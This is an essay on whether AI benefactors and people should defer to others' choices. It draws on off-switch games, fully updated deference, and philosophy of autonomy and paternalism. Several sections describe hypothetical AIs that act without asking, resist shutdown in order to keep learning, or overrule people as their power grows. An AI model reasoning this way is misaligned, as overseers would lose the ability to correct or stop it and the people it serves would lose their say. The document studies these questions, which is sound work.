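A robot that works with someone for a long time can learn what she wants from her orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never gives a bad one. If she does give bad orders, the robot does better by sometimes doing what she seems to want instead of what she said. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only orders to do what it would have done anyway. The worse the human was at giving orders, the more she eventually gained from the robot's disobedience, although it took longer to learn what she wanted.

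These gains depend on the robot having an adequate model of what people might want. Suppose a travel-booking robot's model includes price and speed but not fear of flying. A man who is afraid of flying orders the slow, expensive train. No preference in its model would explain this, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and books a flight. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out things people care about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes everything people care about, plus some irrelevant things, obeys more than it would with a perfect model but still does better than one that always obeys.

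They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. It obeys the first ten orders, say, and checks whether it can make sense of each one individually. If it often can't, its model probably lacks something important, and it should keep obeying. For now, they recommend building robots that err on the side of obedience.

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop an AI assistant from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice's answer is always right, the average is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking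 has the higher average.

In the table above, a robot with 90% confidence could tolerate an error rate of up to 10%. Rob can tolerate only a much lower rate because Alice loses 45 on average if she misses a hotel she would have liked, and only 5 if she gets one she dislikes. Misleading answers are common enough for this to matter, since people mishear one another, lie, and deceive themselves about what they want.

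Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer as long as Rob is free to ignore it, but Rob would then book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth points out that once the AI in the off-switch game allows for misleading answers, whether it accepts correction depends on its starting beliefs about people's preferences. Designers may find those beliefs just as hard to get right as an exact statement of what people value. The game had seemed to offer safety without such a statement, because people could correct the AI's mistakes. But an AI might be quite sure, for example, that people would accept a permanently orange sky if that stopped climate change, and go ahead without asking.

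### Learning first and deciding later

An AI may also resist correction because it expects to learn more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of three goals is right and treats what people do as evidence. When its programmers try to switch it off, it could conclude that it has been pursuing the wrong goal and let them. But it might expect a better result from stopping them and studying people until it had nothing more to learn, at which point it would have no reason to defer and could pursue the right goal itself.

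Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. But this would also remove its reason to defer. It let people take over only because it thought their actions were a good guide to the right goal, and if they are, it can learn from them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI has a reason to learn which colour people prefer, but nothing it learned would make it give up paperclips.

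The objection is much weaker if the AI's studies would lead it to what people really want. Arbital accepts that designers who could ensure this would have solved most of the problem, and could let the AI improve itself at any speed. Similarly, a friend who has learned exactly which dolls the collector wants can stop asking her and still be deferentially kind, since he buys them because she wants them. She is worse off for not being asked if he is wrong about the dolls, or if she would rather choose for herself.

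### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the AI knows some things that the human doesn't. In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, which only she can see. The AI has a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI can see which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

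| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the woman should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The AI and the woman want exactly the same thing and neither makes a mistake, but she does better if it sometimes acts without asking.

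Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less sometimes makes the best policy less deferential rather than more.

Full communication would help in this example. If the AI could tell the woman which code it had, she would choose correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. But if she told the AI which version she had, the AI could also average 2 by choosing for her. With full communication, then, the average is the same whether or not the AI defers. A much more capable AI may know things that no human has the time or ability to take in, and deferring would then lead to worse results again.

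### Deference valued for itself

The benefactors in these models defer only in order to get a better result for the other person. Many people also think that a person has the right to run her own life, even if someone else could run it better. The Cologne participant who had a strong opinion but refused to dictate anyone's choice seems to have held this view.

We can add this attitude to the off-switch game by letting k be the value that the benefactor places on the human making the decision. The benefactor then defers if k is greater than the cost of deferring:

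k > 2(ε − (1 − p))

If the human errs 5% of the time and the benefactor is 99% confident, the expected loss from deferring is 0.08. The loss rises to only 0.10 when the benefactor is certain, so if k is 0.2, the benefactor will defer however much it knows.

Deference might fade as the benefactor gains power, because power raises the stakes. If the act is worth +200 or −200, deferring can lose as much as 10, and a k of 0.2 makes almost no difference. Deference of this kind therefore persists as power grows only if the benefactor cares more about people's say in larger matters or treats their refusal as a veto. Most people do care more about having a say in larger matters. They would mind a friend choosing their husband more than they would mind a friend choosing their sandwich.

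### Whether the idea survives reflection

A benefactor could also stop valuing other people's say after thinking about it for longer. Oliver Habryka made this argument in the discussion between Soares and Christiano. He thought it possible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would respect the preferences of existing weak agents. But he expected this respect not to last as the AI reflected and gained power, because every word in the phrase "respect the preferences of existing weak agents" depends on unstated assumptions.

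Both "existing" and "preferences" are unclear. A benefactor might decide that nothing is special about the minds already alive, and use its resources to create others it likes better. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would come to this view himself. He also said that he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and that on reflection he might care about some ideal of a rat that is not much like a rat.

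He compared this to the decline of belief in ancient gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods, but those later people don't feel they have betrayed their values, because they no longer think in terms of gods. Habryka expected different minds to revise the idea of kindness in different directions, so an AI's final version would probably do little for humans.

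Christiano replied that this was mainly a prediction about humans who think for a long time, and only incidentally about AI. He did not believe that, with enough time to reflect, people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Another participant expected most people to go on protecting anyone who wanted to stay alive. Habryka answered that the concept of "preferences" is too vague to support such predictions. The participants' own attitudes differed, and one said he felt obliged to respect the artistic intent of bacterial genomes.

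The best reply used the example of a benefactor who is unsure whether respecting a fish's preferences means making it happy, giving it a natural habitat or not interfering with it. On all of these views, some option, probably leaving the fish alive in decent water, is better than killing it. The idea of respecting preferences can therefore be vague and still rule out a great deal. This argument works well against the fear that an AI would kill people, but less well against the fear that it would give them lives they wouldn't have chosen, because different versions of the idea differ on which lives those are. It also fails if the benefactor no longer favours the fish that exist over fish it could create.

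Others doubted that reflection would push anyone so far. A kind person doesn't usually try to be as kind as possible, so she doesn't need to follow the idea to its strangest conclusions. A mind that cares about others might also foresee that further reflection would make it cruel, and avoid it. Habryka's comparison suggests a limit to this defence, since the mind may not see the result as cruel.

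The comparison with gods has a weakness. People stopped serving the ancient gods because they stopped believing the gods existed, but humans would still exist and could still object to their treatment, however an AI described them.

Habryka's argument applies at least as strongly to benefiting people by one's own standard. "Good" is no clearer than "preferences", and a benefactor whose standard is total happiness already has a reason to replace people with happier ones, while a deferential benefactor would have to stop counting people's objections before replacing them.

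### Predictable people

Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that understanding people better can weaken respect for their choices. The more accurately someone can model a person, the less sense it makes to think of that person as a free agent, because even her deepest wishes result from her biology and surroundings. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't worry about letting the rocks fulfil themselves, and Byrnes suspects that a very capable AI would increasingly see humans in much the same way as that person sees the rocks.

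Prediction alone need not have this effect. A woman may know what her husband will order in a restaurant and still let him order it. But suppose she also knows that he will have the fish if she mentions it and the steak if she says nothing. She can no longer leave the choice to him, because whatever she does will settle it. To defer, she would need a view about which influences are fair, which brings back the problem of telling advice from manipulation.

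Byrnes considers the hopeful reply that people already live with this difficulty, since many reject free will in theory but still think in terms of it. Similarly, the moon seems to follow a person walking at night, even if she plans moon missions for a living. But she plans those missions with equations, not with that impression. An AI might likewise plan with an accurate model of people that doesn't include the idea of manipulation. Byrnes adds that people who know how to change others' desires mostly do so, and call it inspiration or leadership.

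The view that deference fades with capability seems too pessimistic about knowledge but roughly right about motives. An advertiser and a therapist may both know how to change what someone wants, but the therapist is more likely to ask first whether the person wants to change. Better understanding gives a benefactor more ways to get round a person's wishes and more opportunities to excuse doing so, but it doesn't give a reason to do it. An AI that already has strong aims of its own would have such a reason. If its aim is people's good by its own standard, it may never have needed the idea of free choice.

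### When nobody can catch the benefactor

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks whether human decency depends on a slim chance of being caught. He presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, and says he went back and forth on it for a long time.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience of imagining being caught, and feeling ashamed, when he is tempted to say something dishonest. The thought deters him somewhat because he could actually be caught. A far more intelligent being could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would hold it back. If it also wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it. On this view, the wish for approval can lead people of similar power to cooperate, but it can't make the very powerful be nice to the weak.

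The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes also noticed that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident he is right, even though they will think less of him. This suggests he is honest mainly because he takes pride in honesty.

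The pessimist argues that this pride needs occasional support from real encounters, and that people start behaving badly when they have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

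Lee is a doubtful example of deference, though, because he publicly defended his government's interference in citizens' private lives. If power left him benevolent, he was benevolent largely by his own standard. Hume would have expected this. If the pessimist is right, growing power would weaken the wish for approval and leave people acting mainly from sympathy, which is paternalistic by itself.

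The Cologne experiment gives the optimist some support, since many participants did not interfere with a powerless stranger's options. But little money was at stake, and the participants knew that researchers would see their decisions.

### The weak among humans

Hume thought that humans relate to animals exactly as the strong relate to the weak creatures he imagined. The comparison still fits fairly well. Animal-welfare laws generally forbid owners to make animals suffer, but let owners decide where the animals live, whether they breed and when they die. An owner may let a dog choose which way to walk, but not whether to see the vet. However, animals can't tell people what they want, so it is hard to know whether people overrule animals because animals are weak or because they are hard to understand. Power alone also doesn't determine how much people care about animals. In one of Byrnes's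 examples, people who have always thought of bees as machines start to care about them when their friends do.

Hume also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised tempted them to imagine that they were dealing with such helpless creatures, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Kindness disappeared along with respect for claims, so power may weaken a benefactor's own-standard benevolence as much as its deference. The helplessness was imagined, since these peoples could in fact reason, resent and resist. A benefactor may therefore stop deferring because it overestimates the capability gap.

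Hume wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. Baier thinks the whole passage was really about relations between men and women. The case fits Hume's theory, since on his account women won their rights by having some power over men.

Parents usually defer to their children more as the children grow up. The off-switch game predicts the same behaviour from a parent who cares only about results, so this may not show that deference itself increases as the capability gap closes. Suppose a mother is 80% sure that her son's plan is bad, and that stopping a good plan would be as harmful as allowing a bad one. If he is six and wrong about such things 40% of the time, she should overrule him. If he is 18 and wrong 10% of the time, she should let him decide, because she is now more likely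 to be wrong than he is. By then he can also leave home, so Hume's explanation fits as well.

A better test is a frail old woman with a clear mind who depends on her daughter for food, money and transport. The daughter has nearly all the power, but the mother still knows best what she wants. Some daughters in this position let their mothers decide, and others take over. The mother has a legal right to decide, at least about her own body. Under Cardozo's rule, she can refuse an operation however helpless she is.

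She can rely on this rule because a court will enforce it against a surgeon who is much stronger than she is. Children similarly depend on other adults to defend their rights against their parents. The weak can therefore keep their claims as long as some of the strong will enforce them against the rest. No court could enforce a rule against a benefactor more capable than everyone else combined, so people's claims would depend entirely on its willingness to respect them.

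## If autonomy is part of wellbeing, does the contrast disappear?

A benefactor that nobody could restrain might still leave people to run their own lives if it believed this was good for them. If living by one's own choices is part of a good life, a benefactor with a correct standard will let people decide most things, and will usually act as a deferential one would. On this view, the doctors who hid cancer diagnoses from their patients went wrong because their standard of the patients' good left out knowing the truth and making one's own decisions, not because they used their own standard.

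A broad standard does give a benefactor more reason to listen. *Relational Autonomy, the Right to Reject Treatment, and Advance Directives in Japan* points out that people often trade health for other goods, for example by taking up dangerous sports. A doctor who cares about everything that is good for the patient may therefore see a refusal of treatment as a sign that something else matters more, while a doctor who cares only about health will see it as an obstacle.

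### Ways to connect choice with wellbeing

Utilitarians who follow Jeremy Bentham hold that only pleasure is good for people in itself. Darwall (2006) explains in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that freedom can still be very useful on this view, because people may be the best judges of what they will enjoy and may also enjoy deciding. But if someone else could choose more pleasant meals for a man, and he didn't mind, then on this view he would lose nothing by letting them.

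John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) has a chapter on individuality as one of the elements of wellbeing. Stephen Darwall takes Mill to mean that living by one's own values is part of happiness as well as a means to it. James Griffin later listed autonomy among the things that make a life good, along with accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships. Joseph Raz also thought that people in modern societies need autonomy to live well, but that it is valuable only when they use it to pursue something worthwhile. A benefactor who followed Raz would have less reason to leave someone alone with a worthless hobby.

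Desire theories connect the two even more closely, because they hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If they are right, giving the doll collector a doll because she wants it may be the same as benefiting her. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a paper on barely conscious patients, notes that few if any theorists count every desire. Most add conditions, such as that the person be fully informed. Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, counts only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person. A man who drags himself to the dentist wants to go in some sense, but going doesn't appeal to him, so Heathwood wouldn't count that desire.

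Darwall rejects desire theories of welfare. Environmentalists work for results that will arrive long after they are dead, and it is hard to believe that they benefit from these results as much as they care about them. Darwall suspects that preference theories became popular with economists and utilitarians because people seem entitled to something like a vote in matters that concern them. If so, the theories' appeal comes from respect for people's choices, and they may be wrong about what makes a life go well.

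### What psychologists have measured

Much of the evidence that autonomy is good for people comes from work on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. According to the theory, everyone needs competence, a sense of belonging, and autonomy, which here means the feeling that one's actions come from oneself.

Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, combined 90 reports on schoolchildren. Children who felt more autonomous tended to have higher wellbeing and fewer problems such as burnout and depression, while those who felt controlled tended to show the opposite pattern. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) combined 881 samples totalling 443,556 people. People who received more support from others for their needs for autonomy, competence and belonging reported much higher wellbeing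 and performed somewhat better.

Vite and colleagues found a stronger overall link between autonomy and wellbeing in East Asia than in the United States, Canada and Northern Europe, although some critics consider autonomy a Western ideal that matters less in East Asia. Perhaps autonomy matters more to people who seldom get it. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the link between autonomy and fewer problems was stronger in the United States and Canada. One study of Chinese children fits the critics' view, since competence and belonging were associated with fewer symptoms of depression but autonomy was not. Vite and colleagues list *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017), which compared American with East Asian studies, among research that found no significant difference between cultures.

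These correlations don't establish that autonomy is a component of wellbeing. A depressed child may feel controlled because she is depressed. Even if autonomy makes people happier, it may be only a means to wellbeing, as sleep is. *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* distinguishes being a means to wellbeing from being part of it, and correlations can't show which is true of autonomy. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the meta-analyses and found strong support for the theory, but they acknowledge that the method has limitations, and Ryan is not a neutral judge because he is a founder of the theory.

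Autonomy in the psychologists' sense doesn't require making one's own choices, so a woman who gladly leaves her medical decisions to her son can be fully autonomous. Vite and colleagues excluded studies that measured only opportunities for choice. Culture seems to matter more when researchers do measure choice. In a 1999 study by Iyengar and Lepper, choosing for oneself was more strongly linked to motivation and performance among white Americans than among Asian Americans. A benefactor guided by the research on feelings of autonomy could decide everything for people, as long as they felt that the decisions were their own.

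It could also give people more freedom than they want. Chen and colleagues (2015) studied young people in the United States, Belgium, China and Peru, and found that autonomy was associated with wellbeing regardless of how much they wanted it. If autonomy is good even for those who don't want it, a benefactor with a correct standard has some reason to make the woman hear her diagnosis and decide for herself, while a deferential benefactor would let her leave both to her son.

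### A man who refuses a feeding tube

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) describes a patient, Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation carries little risk and would do him a great deal of good, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor must not operate.

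An example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of including autonomy in a doctor's standard. Suppose the tube would give Bob five more years, each with 4 units of goods such as friendship and enjoyment, and 3 units of autonomy from running his own life. Overruling him now would take away 10 units of autonomy.

| What the doctor considers | Gain from operating | Cost of overruling Bob | What she does | Extra life needed to justify operating |
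|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other goods | 20 | 0 | Operates | Any |
| Only autonomy | 15 | 10 | Operates | Over 3.3 years |
| All his goods | 35 | 10 | Operates | Over 1.4 years |
| All his goods, with four times the weight on overruling him herself | 35 | 40 | Leaves him alone | Over 5.7 years |
| Only whether he has refused | Not considered | Not considered | Leaves him alone | No amount |

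A doctor who counts autonomy as one good among others will overrule Bob if the other goods outweigh it. A doctor who cares only about Bob's autonomy will overrule him too, because overriding one choice today keeps him alive to make choices for five more years. Cannell's empowering AI would never let a person give up on life, for the same reason.

Darwall describes a similar trade-off between people. Suppose that interfering with A's choices would shock B out of interfering with C's. If interference is simply a bad outcome, it makes no difference whether you interfere with A or B interferes with C, and you ought to interfere with A if that would protect both C and D. Darwall thinks A has a claim against you in particular, which gives you a reason to leave A alone whatever B does.

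A doctor who follows a desire theory will usually obey Bob, but not always. Bob might refuse the operation but want even more to live to see his granddaughter's wedding next year. If what is good for him is getting what he wants most, the doctor should operate despite his refusal. If the theory counts the desires of his whole life, she also has to consider every desire he would have and satisfy in the next five years.

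She could also change what he wants. If a sedative made Bob want the tube, he would get both the operation and his wish. A desire theorist who wants to exclude such desires needs a clause against manipulation, as the formula for empowerment did.

Bob might instead refuse because he wants his savings to go to his granddaughter rather than a nursing home. He may be knowingly giving up some of his own good for hers. A doctor who aims only at his good has a reason to stop him, however accurate her standard is. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* considers a patient who wants to choose for himself even though he believes others could choose better. Someone could reply that choosing for himself always makes his life go better, but this requires autonomy to outweigh whatever he loses by choosing badly.

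### Refusals that settle the matter

A doctor can do what her patient Bob wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect him. Groll imagines her weighing Bob's refusal with everything else that bears on his good, then telling him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly object that it wasn't her decision to make. Groll calls a refusal "substantially decisive" if it outweighs everything else in a judgment of the patient's good. He thinks Bob's refusal should be "structurally decisive", meaning it settles the matter and makes the doctor's view of his good irrelevant.

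Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who refuses the same operation but is too confused to understand it and has never been competent to decide. Carl's surrogate can properly treat his refusal as one factor in what is good for him. Forcing the operation on him might be traumatic, for example, and shaping his own life as far as he can may also be good for him. The surrogate might therefore leave Carl alone, as Bob's doctor should leave Bob alone, but she would be right to weigh Carl's refusal before deciding.

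Groll's idea draws on what Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains it with Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness has nothing to do with whether the investment is good, but it gives her a reason not to act on her opinion of it. Bob's refusal likewise gives the doctor a reason not to act on her opinion of what is good for him.

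Darwall makes a similar point about parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. They might consider how much her independence contributes to her wellbeing and conclude that vegetables contribute more. Darwall thinks that they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that their behaviour would be disrespectful even if they were right. She has the authority to demand that they stop and to hold them to account if they don't, whether or not their stopping would be good for her. When she was a small child, they could properly have considered only her welfare.

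This kind of respect protects refusals better than requests. Bob can refuse surgery, but Groll notes that he can't necessarily demand it, since the doctor may have reasons against it unrelated to Bob's good. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* also observes that people don't usually think patients have a right to demand treatment. *Refusals and Requests in Defense of Consistency* argues for a smaller difference, because if a doctor's opinion about harm can't override a refusal, it shouldn't be enough to deny a request either. If respect applies only to refusals, it gives people a veto and is only part of deferential kindness.

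### Respect that never yields

Respect of this kind has implausible implications in some cases. In one that van Oosterum adapts from the philosopher Richard Arneson, a young man named Tom wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps that someone else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home from an animal shelter. Tom isn't mentally ill or incompetent, and he knows he will probably change his mind, but he won't listen to his friends. Most people would think it permissible for his friends to stop him.

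If Tom's will excludes every reason based on his good, his friends may not stop him for his own sake, however much he stands to lose. If they may stop him when he stands to lose enough, they are weighing his will against his good, and his will no longer excludes anything. Van Oosterum considers ways to limit the exclusion and finds each arbitrary or inadequate. If it doesn't apply to choices that lead to death, it is unclear why it should apply to choices that lead to agony. If it applies only to informed choices, it still applies to Tom's, because he is well informed.

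A defender of exclusion can doubt that Tom is competent, since he is ready to die over a rabbit and expects to feel differently soon. His friends could also make him wait a week, which would overrule him much less than an operation would overrule Bob. These replies work for Tom but not for someone who sticks with a foolish and fatal choice for months. Few people would leave such a person alone in every case, so respect probably has to yield sometimes.

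Van Oosterum proposes weighing a person's good against respect for the person's choice, with other facts affecting how much each counts. Tom's good counts for a lot because he could have a long life ahead of him, and his choice counts for little because it isn't very significant even to him. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may also die, but her choice counts for much more because it expresses her faith.

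On this account, the difference between respecting people and promoting their good may be one of weight after all. But a respectful benefactor can give extra weight to its own interference, as in the fourth row of the table. That doctor considers overruling Bob four times as bad as his losing the same amount of autonomy in some other way. She would therefore leave him alone in some cases where a doctor who simply promoted his autonomy would operate. In Darwall's example, she would interfere with A only to prevent more than four similar interferences by B.

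Even this extra weight would not be enough in every case. If Tom and the Jehovah's Witness could each live another 50 years, saving either of them would gain 350 units. Counting a loss of 40 units for overriding Tom would still let his friends stop him, but the Witness's refusal would have to count for more than 350 units, almost nine times as much as Bob's, to protect her.

Giving autonomy a heavy weight does protect people against a benefactor's smaller mistakes. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea might think a daily cup worth 1 unit to a person, which is far too little to justify forcing anyone to drink it. But no finite weight would restrain a missionary who believes that an unbaptised person will suffer for ever. A rule that refusals always settle the matter would restrain him, although it gives the wrong answer about Tom.

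### What a standard with autonomy has to contain

In the earlier example with invented bit counts, a full account of the human good took 1,000 bits for each entry on Frankena's list, which includes freedom. If freedom means living by one's own choices, defining it requires a procedure for working out what a person wants, which took 5,000 bits. Replacing freedom's original 1,000 bits with these 5,000 raises the total for the benefactor's standard from 22,060 bits to 26,060, compared with 6,000 for deference. The benefactor's standard becomes more respectful by including the procedure that makes up most of the deferential standard.

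On a desire theory, that procedure is nearly the whole standard, so both dispositions take about 6,000 bits. The standard is slightly longer because it also has to exclude wants such as Bob's wish to provide for his granddaughter.

Autonomy is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Another entry, *Personal Autonomy*, says that philosophers disagree widely about what it takes to govern oneself. A benefactor who adds autonomy to its standard therefore has to decide which of a person's motives are really hers and which influences are fair, and these are also two of the hardest things to specify in a full statement of deference.

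It also has to decide which choices deserve weight. The philosopher Laura Valentini proposes a duty to respect other people's commitments if they are authentic, morally permissible and not too burdensome to respect. In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that this duty exists, and imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. Nieswandt sees no duty to do so, and thinks any reason to humour the neighbour would more plausibly come from the neighbour's happiness than from respect.

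Nieswandt also objects that Valentini's conditions mostly determine what the duty of respect requires. A baker may overrule an apprentice who refuses to serve ethnic minorities, because racism is impermissible, but the baker knows this from a separate moral theory, not from the duty of respect. Nieswandt can't predict what the duty would require if the apprentice instead refused to serve customers who brought plastic bags.

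Van Oosterum's weights raise the same problem. A benefactor who sees no value in religion may think the Jehovah's Witness's refusal matters as little as Tom's. It would then give her the transfusion by its own standard, while believing it had given her autonomy its proper weight. To avoid this, it would have to ask how much the refusal matters to her and set aside its own opinion of her faith, as a deferential benefactor must.
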